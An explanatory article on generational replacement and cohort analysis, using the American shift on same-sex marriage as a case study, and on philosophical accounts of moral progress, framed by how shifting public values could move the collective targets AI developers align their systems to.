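# Generational Replacement, Moral Progress and Value Shifts Caused by AI

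## What is generational replacement, and why does it matter for AI?

Generational replacement is change in a population's average view that happens because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. The average can move a long way without anyone changing their mind. Sociologists and demographers use the idea to explain how societies come to accept things they once rejected. It matters for AI because some AI developers have begun to ask the public which values their systems should follow, and who makes up the public keeps changing.

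Suppose that in 2045 a developer surveys the public to help decide which values its AI should follow. Adults under thirty disagree sharply with their parents and grandparents on several moral questions. They have also talked to AI assistants since childhood, including some made by this developer. Perhaps the young have seen something their elders missed, and the developer should follow them. Or their views may reflect the influence of the developer's own AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this feedback loop mathematically. The developer couldn't tell from the survey which explanation was right, because the answers would look the same in both cases.

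### Cohorts, periods and ages

A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years, such as Generation X, the Americans born from 1965 through 1980. In 2015, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported a typical case of generational replacement. The share of Americans with no organised religion had grown since 2007, largely because the young adults entering the population were less likely to have one than the old people they replaced.

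Within-cohort change is change in the average view of people born in the same years, as they change their minds. Among American baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964), support for legal marijuana fell from 47% in 1978 to 17% in 1990, then rose to 50% by 2015.

Three more terms describe what causes a difference or change in people's views or behavior. A period effect influences people of all ages at about the same time, as when Americans of every generation lost trust in government around the end of the Vietnam War and the Watergate affair. An age effect comes with growing older, regardless of birth year. For example, people tend to vote more as they age. A cohort effect is a lasting effect of events on people born at a particular time. Pew gives the example of Americans who came of age during the Great Depression and supported the Democratic Party for decades afterward.

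Replacement can permanently shift the average only if the gap between young and old is a cohort effect. If the gap comes from age, today's young people will move toward their elders' views as they grow older, the next young cohort will start where they started, and the average will not change.

A single survey cannot separate the two, because any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third (someone aged 50 in 2016 was born around 1966). Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends using at least fifty years of data, so that several generations can be compared at the same stages of life, and a statistical model, which rests on assumptions of its own. Pew's researchers applied such a model to nearly sixty years of census surveys to estimate how many people aged 23 to 38 would be married if all of them had the traits peculiar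 to one generation. The estimates were 38% for Millennials and 68% for the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945, though the model grouped them with older people), which is good evidence of a generational difference. An earlier comparison had also suggested a generational difference in how many people move house, but that gap disappeared when the researchers applied the model.

The political climate of the 1980s explains why boomers turned against marijuana in that decade better than their entering middle age does. It can also explain why only 21% of Generation X favoured legalisation in 1990, when its oldest members were in their early to mid-twenties, whereas 43% of boomers had favoured it at a similar age in 1973.

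### Why early adulthood matters

Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, called the process by which a society renews its members "demographic metabolism" and saw each new cohort as an opportunity for society to change. The case for replacement as a major force rests on the claim that people form most of their views when young and then largely keep them. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, distinguished two versions of this claim. The impressionable years hypothesis is that people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which their openness drops steeply and stays low. The increasing persistence hypothesis is that resistance to change builds gradually throughout life.

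Researchers can check how settled adults' views are by asking the same people the same questions several times. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used three interviews, about two years apart, from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. If people change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if their answers only vary around a fixed position, the first two should predict the third equally well. About 40% of the 183 questions showed no lasting change, and most of the rest showed little. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) got a stronger result with a second method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. Of the 536 tests they ran on the same questions, 71% favoured settled views, 16% favoured lasting change, and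 the rest were inconclusive.

Four years is a short time to detect a change of mind. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer records to argue that adults do keep changing in lasting ways, if only by small amounts. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, then tried to shift the debate from whether adults change to how much. It took 609 survey items from five countries, set aside random fluctuation in people's answers, and estimated what share of the remaining variation came from people changing during the study. The median was about 9%, and no item exceeded 26%. The other 91% or so includes everything that happened to people before their first interview, so it isn't all due to adolescence. For a sixty-year-old respondent, it includes decades of adult life.

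There is good support for the claim that adults' views change little on most subjects, though they are not fixed. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, concludes that most contemporary cultural change comes through generational replacement, and attributes about 85% of the change in American views on interracial marriage to it. He acknowledges that issues that receive a lot of public attention may be exceptions, and names gay rights as a likely one.

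When adults' views are settled, public opinion changes only through replacement, which is slow. If adult life lasts sixty years, from 18 to 78, and all cohorts are the same size, one adult in sixty is replaced each year. If 70% of those entering hold some view and 40% of those leaving do, the share of adults who hold it rises by (70 − 40) ÷ 60, or half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a thirty-point shift would take sixty years. By contrast, boomers' views on marijuana shifted thirty points in twelve years, while opinion across the country was moving in the same direction.

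They also make replacement hard to reverse. Suppose everyone who turns 18 from 2030 to 2044 adopts a new view because of some influence, which then stops, so that later cohorts hold the old view. The affected cohorts make up a quarter of all adults in 2045. If their views have settled, a quarter of adults will still hold the new view in 2090, when the oldest affected cohort reaches 78. A developer that found a fault in its assistants in 2045 could correct it within weeks, but would have no comparable way to change the views of these cohorts.

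The average change in a cohort's attitudes can hide large differences between its members. Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, followed White Americans' attitudes toward the police before and after an officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, people aged 18 to 24 became less favourable by 0.12 on average, and people over 50 by 0.02, as the idea of formative years predicts. But the young Democrats moved by 0.19 and the young Republicans by 0.01. Keskintürk followed people for at most four years after the killing, so nobody yet knows whether the change will last a lifetime.

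### How a population's values reach an AI system

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. A collective alignment target is the set of values, drawn from many people, that a developer builds a system to serve. Developers give a system those values in three main ways, which they often combine.

Preference ratings are the most widely used form of human feedback for training AI systems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. The developer then trains the AI system further to produce high-scoring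 answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people provide the ratings for models that serve billions.

Surveys are a more deliberate route. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests on which reasonable people might differ, and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). OpenAI's researchers compared the rankings with the company's existing rules, found agreement about 80% of the time, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some proposals and set others aside, so the public had only an advisory role.

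The rules in question are an example of written principles, the remaining route. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a "constitution". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Company staff write most of these principles, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) offered an early method for drawing them from the public. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of principles as an election in which the candidates are values and several can win. It notes that the 2024 method came with no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views.

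Whenever the people consulted disagree about values, each of these routes works somewhat like a vote, and the result depends on who is voting. Say that 80% of younger adults and 40% of older adults prefer answer A to answer B. If younger adults are 20% of the people consulted, A has 48% support and loses. Once they are 30%, A has 52% and wins. The target has moved even though nobody in either group has changed their mind. Generational replacement will move any collective target in this way if the developer keeps it up to date.

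### Change, cause and value

The developer of 2045 therefore has to ask whether moral views changed, what caused the change, and whether it was for the better. People easily confuse these questions, partly because "the young think differently now" can sound like an answer to all three.

To tell whether views changed, the developer would need repeated surveys with comparable answers from earlier decades, ideally from people who were then the same age as the young people surveyed in 2045. A gap between young and old in 2045 is not enough evidence, because it may be an age effect that was just as wide in 2015.

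To find the cause of a change in values, researchers have to compare it with what would otherwise have happened. An AI-induced shift is the part of the change that would not have occurred without the influence of AI systems. It may be all of the change, a small part of it or none. Keskintürk's study of the Floyd protests shows how hard this comparison can be. Practically every American had heard of the killing, so there was no unexposed group to use as a control, and he could only measure how much more some groups' attitudes changed than others'. If nearly everyone under thirty in 2045 has grown up with AI assistants, researchers will have the same problem, and the influence they are studying will also have no clear starting date.

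Judging whether the change was for the better requires a moral standard, which survey data cannot supply. Generational replacement is compatible with both moral progress, which is change for the better by a stated standard, and moral drift, which is change with no tendency toward the better. Ryder wrote that new cohorts bring a potential for change "without specification of its content or direction". *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that human preferences are relevant evidence for AI alignment but not its final standard, because a majority can want something that badly burdens a minority.

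Knowing what caused a change in values also doesn't show whether the change is good. A young person can come to a sound moral view through an AI assistant, as others have through a teacher or a novel, and can come to a bad one without any AI involvement. But the cause does affect how much young people's agreement is worth as evidence. If a developer's assistants taught a cohort to hold a view, the cohort's agreement gives the developer little independent reason to think the view is correct.

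Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual rating methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a single shared judgment. When raters' answers change from one decade to the next, the scores change too, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether the new raters have corrected an old mistake or absorbed the habits of an earlier model.

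## How much of the shift on same-sex marriage came from replacement?

*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey and 187 from the American National Election Studies, and found that American opinion had moved further and faster on same-sex marriage than on any other subject. In 1988, 11.6% of Americans agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and by 2016, 59.2% did. Opinion on abortion is more typical. In 1972, 48.9% thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did.

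Replacement alone cannot explain such a fast change. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.7 points a year between 1988 and 2016. With one adult in sixty replaced each year, replacement could add that much only if every new adult was in favour and everyone who died had been opposed. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) cites General Social Survey figures that put support among people aged 18 to 34 at just 47% in 2006. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds.

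### Dividing a change into two parts

Researchers usually answer such questions with linear decomposition, a method the sociologist Glen Firebaugh set out in 1989. It needs repeated surveys in which a new sample of people answers the same question each time. The researcher pools the answers and fits a formula, called a regression, that predicts a person's answer from the interview year and the person's birth year.

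The regression produces two coefficients. The year coefficient is the change in support, for each year that passes, among people with the same year of birth. The birth-year coefficient is the difference in support, within any one survey, between people born a year apart. The researcher then multiplies each by the relevant stretch of time:

Within-cohort change = year coefficient × (last survey year − first survey year)

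Replacement = birth-year coefficient × (mean birth year in the last survey − mean birth year in the first)

In an invented country surveyed in 2000 and 2020, support for same-sex marriage rises by 1 point a year among people born in the same year, and in each survey it is half a point higher for each later year of birth. The average respondent is 45 in 2000, and so was born in 1955. In 2020 the average respondent is 49, and was born in 1971. Within-cohort change adds 1 × 20, or 20 points, and replacement adds 0.5 × 16, or 8 points. Replacement therefore accounts for 29% of the 28-point rise. The mean birth year rose by only 16 years in two decades because the population aged, which slowed replacement.

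### What the method cannot separate

The regression has to leave out age. Survey year and birth year already determine a person's age, so the regression cannot estimate a separate effect for each of the three.

Suppose that each year of ageing changes a person's support by *A* points, each passing calendar year changes everyone's by *P*, and each later year of birth adds *C*. A person's support, apart from a constant, is then *A* × age + *P* × year + *C* × birth year. Since age is year minus birth year, this equals (*P* + *A*) × year + (*C* − *A*) × birth year. The year coefficient therefore combines period and age effects, and the birth-year coefficient combines cohort and age effects. More interviews would make the estimates of both coefficients more precise but wouldn't separate the effects.

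In the invented country, *P* + *A* is 1 and *C* − *A* is 0.5. Two explanations fit the surveys equally well. In the first, ageing has no effect (*A* is zero), so the young belong to a more supportive cohort and will stay that way. In the second, people lose half a point of support with every year they age (*A* is −0.5), so *C* is zero, *P* is 1.5, and the young are more supportive only because they are young. The accounts still show 8 points of replacement in the second case, but these only offset most of the 10 points that each cohort loses by growing twenty years older.

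Researchers have to choose between these explanations using evidence or assumptions from outside the regression, and they have not always stated their assumptions. *The Liberalization of American Attitudes to Homosexuality* attributes the conflicting results of earlier studies to these unstated assumptions. The split between within-cohort change and replacement is therefore a fairly reliable description of what changed the average, but much weaker evidence that the differences between young and old are permanent.

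### Acceptance of same-sex relations, 1973 to 2018

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) made the most detailed use of the method in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*. They used General Social Survey interviews with 39,772 people born between 1884 and 1996. They analyzed answers to a question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, and counted only "not wrong at all" as acceptance. They chose this question over the one on marriage because interviewers did not ask about marriage until the late 1980s.

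Acceptance rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 57.9% of the change to people within cohorts becoming more accepting and 37.0% to replacement. (The article's text gives the total rise as 37.0 points, but its table gives 47.0, and only the larger figure fits the percentages.) They also divided the 45 years into three periods, with these results in percentage points:

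| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to a change that was not linear.

Between 1973 and 1991, more accepting cohorts replaced less accepting ones, but people within each cohort became less accepting, so the national average barely moved. *America's liberalization in attitudes toward homosexuality, 1973 to 1998* also found that Americans' moral views of homosexuality grew more negative until 1990, even as they became steadily less willing to restrict gay people's civil liberties.

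The fall in acceptance within cohorts could have come from a climate that turned people of all ages against homosexuality, or from people becoming less accepting as they aged. The age problem matters a great deal here. The year coefficient for 1973 to 1991 was −0.26 points and the birth-year coefficient was +0.28, so an ageing effect of about a quarter of a point a year could produce nearly the whole pattern, with almost no lasting difference between cohorts. By 2002 to 2018 the birth-year coefficient had doubled to 0.56. Unless the effect of ageing had grown stronger, at least half of the later gap between young and old must be a real cohort difference.

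Replacement raised support throughout, by about 0.3 points a year in the first period and 0.5 in the last. Within-cohort change went from −0.3 points a year to +1.3, which is why the shift was so fast. Rosenfeld dates the turn to 1992, when opinion on gay rights began to grow more favourable in every birth cohort. He links it to Bill Clinton's promises to gay voters in that year's presidential campaign and to the number of gay people who came out during the decade. Kranjac and Wagmiller don't claim to identify a cause, and they concede that any choice of dividing years is arbitrary.

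The overall split is fairly robust. Using logistic rather than linear regression put the share from replacement at 45.2%, and using all four possible answers instead of two put it at 44.6%. Adjusting for changes in the population's race and ethnicity, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance shrank the replacement effect by 46%. It seems that newer cohorts were more accepting partly because they differed from older ones in traits like these. Replacement is no less real for this, but the result suggests that a good part of it came from slow changes in how Americans live and what they believe, rather than from anything the young had concluded about homosexuality in particular.

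### Marriage, and the people who changed their minds

Views on same-sex relations can differ from views on same-sex marriage, since a person can think gay sex is wrong and still think the state should let gay couples marry. Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, attributed about a third of the change in views on marriage to replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) similarly found that the rise was mainly a period effect, using data from 13,483 adults interviewed in 1988 and from 2004 to 2018.

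All of these studies infer changes of mind from samples of different people, but Lee and Mutz put the same question to the same 1,378 Americans in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016. The choices were full marriage rights, civil unions and no legal recognition. Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points, and none of that came from replacement, because nobody could join the panel by turning 18. By Rosenfeld's figures, support in the whole population rose from 39% to 59% over roughly the same years. The comparison is rough because the surveys worded the question differently, but 13 points out of 20 is close to the two thirds that Baunach's estimate leaves for people changing their minds.

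Between one interview and the next, 16% to 29% of the panel changed their answer, mostly toward more support. How far people moved did not depend on their age, sex, race, income, region or education, although Lee and Mutz had expected some groups to move more than others. Republicans started from a lower level of support than Democrats and moved further.

To find out why people changed, Lee and Mutz compared each person only with their own earlier answers, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits such as upbringing. Three things went with growing support:

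- Learning that a friend or relative was gay raised the probability of supporting full marriage rights by more than 20 points. The share of the panel who knew of one rose from 64.0% to 71.3%.
- Becoming less religious had a large effect on the few people whose habits changed drastically. The predicted probability of support was 18.9% for someone attending services more than once a week and 53.3% for the same person after they stopped going.
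- Gaining more education also raised support, though only about 10% of the panel did so.

Contact with gay friends and relatives mattered most overall. Becoming more tolerant could also lead people to hear more from their gay friends, but the results held up in a further analysis that allowed for this. All these changes together explain about 4 of the 13 points of the shift within individuals.

### An exception to the rule

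Such changes of mind were rare across Kiley and Vaisey's 183 survey items. For one item, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman pregnant after a rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If they had only been wavering around a settled view, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview. 147 did, so perhaps 18 people, under 1% of the sample, had lastingly changed their minds. Three quarters of the other items showed even less lasting change.

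Gay rights stood out because all six items on the subject, including the one on marriage, showed lasting change. They did so even though the method registers no change when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction. It must therefore understate a shift as broad as the one Lee and Mutz found.

Kiley and Vaisey contrast gay marriage with marijuana legalisation. Opinion on legalisation also moved a long way, but they conclude that it did so mainly through replacement. The blind spot is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, because the baby boomers' own views on marijuana moved a long way too.

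They had expected gay rights to be an exception because political leaders changed position. Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage between 2006 and 2014, and some Republicans followed. If leaders drove the change, the people most inclined to listen to them should have changed their views most. Lee and Mutz found no larger shift among Democrats or African Americans in response to Obama, among Catholics in response to Pope Francis, or among residents of states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage. This is evidence against people simply copying their leaders. It doesn't rule out a broader influence, since a president's change of position could affect national opinion without affecting his own supporters most.

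A study of eight other countries at first seems to show something different. In *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) examined 56 items from the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2020. They asked 802 people in those countries how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each item. Opinion on the harder topics tended to change more through replacement, though the effect was small. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that views on sensitive subjects may be central to a person's outlook, or that people may discuss such subjects so little that they seldom meet a reason to reconsider.

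They found that homosexuality was one of the topics on which differences between cohorts explained more of the variation in people's answers than changes within cohorts did, even in the United States. Their measure, τ (tau), is the amount of variation that birth cohort alone can predict, divided by the amount that a second model can predict when it also lets each cohort's average change over time. A τ of 1 would mean that cohorts never changed. For American views of homosexuality, τ was about 0.67.

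This does not contradict Kranjac and Wagmiller's 37%, because τ is not the share of a change that came from replacement. It also reflects the gap between cohorts in any one year. And because later surveys include later cohorts, birth year is correlated with survey year, so τ attributes some of the change within cohorts to birth year. Suppose pollsters survey a hypothetical population for forty years, its ages vary about as widely as those of American adults, and within-cohort change is twice as large as the change from replacement. τ would then be about 0.75, although replacement produced only a third of the change.

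The American case may support the idea that opinions persist when people don't discuss them. Gay people who came out to their families and friends made a difficult subject much harder to avoid, and this kind of contact was the strongest influence Lee and Mutz found. On this reading, which no one has tested directly, opinion moved quickly once people had to talk about the subject.

### The fall since 2023

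Support has since fallen. In May 2026, 65% of Americans thought that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Support had risen from 27% in 1996 to 71% in both 2022 and 2023. Among Republicans it dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%, and among independents it dropped six points to 67%. Support among Democrats stayed at 87%.

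Gallup interviewed 1,001 people, which gives a margin of error of four points. If the earlier polls were about as precise, a six-point gap is barely large enough to rule out chance. But the readings in between were 69% and 68%, and a steady decline is harder to explain by chance.

Replacement cannot be the main cause of a fall this fast. About one adult in twenty leaves the population in three years. Even if every one of them had supported same-sex marriage and every newcomer had opposed it, support would have dropped by only five points. Replacement almost certainly raised support, since Gallup (2026) found it at 78% among people aged 18 to 34 and 52% among those aged 55 and over. If newcomers and those who die differ by that much, replacement would have added about 1.3 points in three years, so support among other adults must have fallen by about seven points to bring the total down by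 six. This effect of replacement may be weakening, since PRRI (2026), an American polling organisation, found that support had grown over time in older age groups but not among adults under 30.

Gallup's question about morality is an even clearer case. The share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in May 2022 to 64% in May 2023, and was 62% in 2026. Replacement could account for less than two points of change in a single year, even under the most extreme assumptions. Support for same-sex marriage did not change between May 2022 and May 2023, which is a good reason to treat views on relations and views on marriage separately.

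Gallup interviews different people each year, so some of the decline among Republicans may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds. But party switching cannot lower the national figure. The timing suggests a period effect on one side of politics. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes, and *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Neither the attacks nor the bills show that politicians led public opinion rather than followed it.

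### What "partly through replacement" means

On the best estimates, replacement produced between a third and a little under half of the American shift on homosexuality and same-sex marriage. A majority accepted same-sex relations by 2018, but Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures imply that acceptance would have reached only about 29% through replacement alone and about 39% through within-cohort change alone.

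The share of a shift that comes from replacement depends on the question and the years covered. For 1973 to 1991, Kranjac and Wagmiller's table puts it at 137%, because replacement pushed acceptance up by more than the total rise. The 37% figure is therefore not a fixed property of moral change, or even of this particular shift.

Replacement's share of the shift also doesn't measure how much influence young people had. Suppose a woman of seventy comes to support same-sex marriage after her grandson tells her that he is gay. The method counts this as within-cohort change, although a young man brought it about. Or suppose a girl's parents changed their minds in the 1990s and raised her to agree with them. When she turns 18, the method counts her as replacement, although her parents held that view before she did. The decomposition measures whose views moved the average, not who persuaded whom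 or whether the change was progress.

The change that came from replacement may also last longer than the change that came from people revising their views. It should persist for decades if the new cohorts' views are settled, whereas people who have changed their minds once can change them back, as many Republicans seem to have done. But adults of every age have changed their minds about same-sex marriage, so the newer cohorts' views may also be less settled than usual.

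Same-sex marriage is therefore a poor example of a society that had to wait for its older members to die before its values could change. Younger people were more supportive from early on, but older people's views shifted as much as younger people's between 2008 and 2016. Anyone who cites the case as a reason to follow the young has to account for how many older people came to agree with them, given time and contact with gay friends or relatives.

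## What would make a change between generations progress?

Surveys can show that moral views changed, but whether the change was progress depends on a moral standard. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, treats what the standard is and whether the change met it as separate questions.

A standard for progress can apply to the result of a change, to the process that produced it, or to both. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explains these options using a distinction the political philosopher John Rawls drew about justice. A criminal trial has a correct result, which is to convict the defendant only if guilty, and a good procedure makes that result more likely. A lottery has no correct winner in advance, so whoever wins a fair draw is the rightful winner. Similarly, a good process of moral change may be evidence that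 the result is better, or it may be what makes the change count as progress. The difference matters for generational replacement because the death of older people does not improve anyone's reasoning.

### Closer to the moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He judges a change by its result, and counts it as progress if it brings people's moral beliefs closer to the truth. He thinks the truth is liberal in a broad sense: people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect for their dignity, and gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. He does not discuss same-sex marriage, but he uses tolerance of homosexuality as an example of reform, and letting gay couples marry on the same terms as others fits his principle of equality.

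Huemer also explains how beliefs could move toward the truth. In his view, people have some ability to recognise moral truths by reflection, but emotion, evolution and culture bias their judgement. They also find it easier to depart from their culture in small steps than in large ones. At any time a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. They persuade others, and a new generation of reformers can start from the improved position. For example, the philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but not atheism. Once people accepted his position, they could more easily see that atheists deserved toleration too.

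Huemer expects reformers to win because they tend to reason better than defenders of the status quo and more often hold influential positions, such as author or professor. But influential people can spread a mistake as easily as a truth, so the reformers' success is a sign of progress only if they are better judges.

### Wider inclusion and fewer unfounded rules

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, start from cases that look like clear progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of equal rights for women, and sort them into ten types. They focus mainly on inclusion, which means extending moral standing to all human beings and some animals. They deny that inclusion is always progress, because a society that gives moral standing to sacred objects may sacrifice people's interests to things that have no interests.

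Buchanan and Powell put the acceptance of same-sex relations under another type of progress, "proper demoralization", in which people rightly stop condemning something that was never wrong. Other examples are the acceptance of lending money at interest and of interracial marriage. They argue that rules against homosexuality deprived gay people of intimacy and partnership as well as sex, and could do so even after the law changed, because people who had absorbed the rules enforced them on themselves. They acknowledge that this verdict assumes a broadly liberal point of view, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that view.

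Buchanan and Powell judge moral progress by both the result and the process that led to it. If a deadly disease declined because the germs died out naturally, the world would be better, but nobody would have made moral progress. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to free men throughout the empire, and some historians suspect he did it to get more taxpayers and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell allow that such a change can count as progress, since people brought it about. They reserve the phrase "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that come through the use or improvement of moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and sympathy.

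### Solving problems together

According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher sees morality as a "social technology" that people invented because their natural sympathy for one another was too limited. He thinks people make moral progress by changing their moral practices to overcome the problems they face, rather than by discovering truths that exist independently of human minds.

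Kitcher calls his method democratic contractualism. It describes an ideal conversation in which everyone affected takes part, has the best available facts, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. Someone asks for relief from a situation, and the participants decide whether the complaint is urgent. If it is, they propose and try out responses until they find one that everyone affected would endorse. A change is progressive if people would keep it through every later round of the same process. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* reads this as a lottery-like view, in which the process alone makes a change count as progress.

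Some people never complain about a restriction that harms them because they have accepted it. Kitcher calls this false consciousness. An example would be a gay man in 1960 who believed that his desires were shameful. Kitcher recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time even when nobody objects.

Kitcher's three model cases of progress are the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love, which he notes was unusually fast. He works out the rules of the ideal conversation by studying cases like these. His method therefore starts from his favourable verdict on same-sex relationships and can't independently support it.

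### Correcting bias

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how anyone can tell whether a change was progress without assuming the answer they prefer. She proposes examining how the change happened. If a society changed its norms because it learned something, that is a reason to believe the new norms are better. She says a society can learn by reducing bias and through "experiments in living", in which people try a new arrangement and see how it works.

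Anderson's cases come from the abolition of slavery. *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (Anderson 2015) argues that traditional philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. After abolition, societies such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how formerly enslaved people disputed the terms, and how their objections helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. Anderson thinks people are more likely to correct a bias when everyone affected can take part.

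Buchanan and Powell illustrate the bias that inequality can produce with a letter quoted by the political writer Alexis de Tocqueville. In it, an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then remarks approvingly that the authorities have tortured one tax protester to death and hanged others in the village beside the family's estate.

The shift on same-sex marriage seems to do fairly well on Anderson's test. Gay people contested the old view themselves, and Lee and Mutz found that learning that a friend or relative was gay most influenced the people who changed their minds. People who had been easy to ignore seem to have corrected a bias. This is evidence of progress but not proof, because people can also learn the wrong lesson from experience.

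### A deeper grasp of old concepts

Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, distinguishes progress in belief from progress in practice. People make progress in belief when they gain a deeper understanding of a moral concept they already have. For example, those who believed in equality among men might come to see that it also applies between men and women. They make progress in practice when they build that understanding into their behaviour or institutions. A change in belief therefore counts as progress if it results in a better understanding, while a change in practice must also come from that understanding.

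A supporter of same-sex marriage could argue in the same way that people already valued commitment and equal treatment, and came to see that they had no good reason to limit marriage to a man and a woman. An opponent will reply that this limit is part of what marriage means. Accepting same-sex marriage counts as progress by Moody-Adams's standard only if the limit was arbitrary, and the two sides disagree about whether it was.

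Changes in practice can also come before changes in belief. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges Moody-Adams's view that better practices put earlier insights into effect. In its example, a couple start inviting their son's boyfriend to dinner, and only later, through doing so, decide that there was nothing wrong with the relationship. Moody-Adams's later work *Making Space for Justice* leaves more room for this, since it treats social movements as a source of moral inquiry as well as political action.

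### When nobody is persuaded

In a hypothetical country, no adult ever changes their mind about same-sex marriage. Support is 30% among the people who die and 75% among those who turn 18. After forty years, two thirds of adults have been replaced and support has risen from 30% to 60%. Could this rise be progress?

Huemer could call the change progress, since the country's beliefs would be closer to what he considers the truth. Buchanan and Powell would want to know why the new adults were more supportive. The change could be progress in the robust sense if those adults had thought about how the old rule treated gay people, but not if supporters had simply had more children, who copied their parents.

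Anderson and Moody-Adams can also count a change between generations as progress, under certain conditions. For Anderson, a society can learn even if none of its older members do, for example when young people grow up seeing how well an experiment in living has worked. For Moody-Adams, the young may understand equality better than their grandparents did. But if the young only repeat what they have heard, nobody has learned anything or understood a concept more deeply.

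Kitcher's definition is harder to apply here. The older people in this country died without being convinced, so no real conversation reached an agreement. If progress has to come from such a conversation, the change doesn't qualify. But the test in his definition is whether people *would* keep the change under ideal conditions, and they might, even if the real country never came close to those conditions.

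### Reasons or surroundings

There is a good argument that new generations can respond to reasons their elders resisted. If a man who threw out his gay son in 1985 now decides that homosexuality is harmless, he has to face what he did. His granddaughter can reach the same conclusion without having anything like that to face. Buchanan and Powell note that a norm can be very hard to change once it is tied to people's identity and other beliefs, but that new generations can learn different norms from their peers. Huemer's point about small steps also applies, since accepting same-sex marriage may be a smaller step for the granddaughter than for her grandfather, given what each grew up believing.

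The reply is that the granddaughter may only have absorbed what was around her. People tend to copy views that are common, or that prestigious or successful people hold, and Buchanan and Powell point out that harmful ideas spread in the same way, citing celebrities who oppose vaccination. Buchanan and Powell (2016) also argue, in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, that people develop exclusionary moral attitudes in response to signs in their early environment that outsiders are a threat. A generation that grew up amid such signs could become more hostile to outsiders without having heard any good argument for hostility.

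People who hold a view for a reason and people who only copied it from their friends could give identical survey answers. If opinion among the young reversed, those who had copied would probably follow their friends back, while the others would need a new reason to change.

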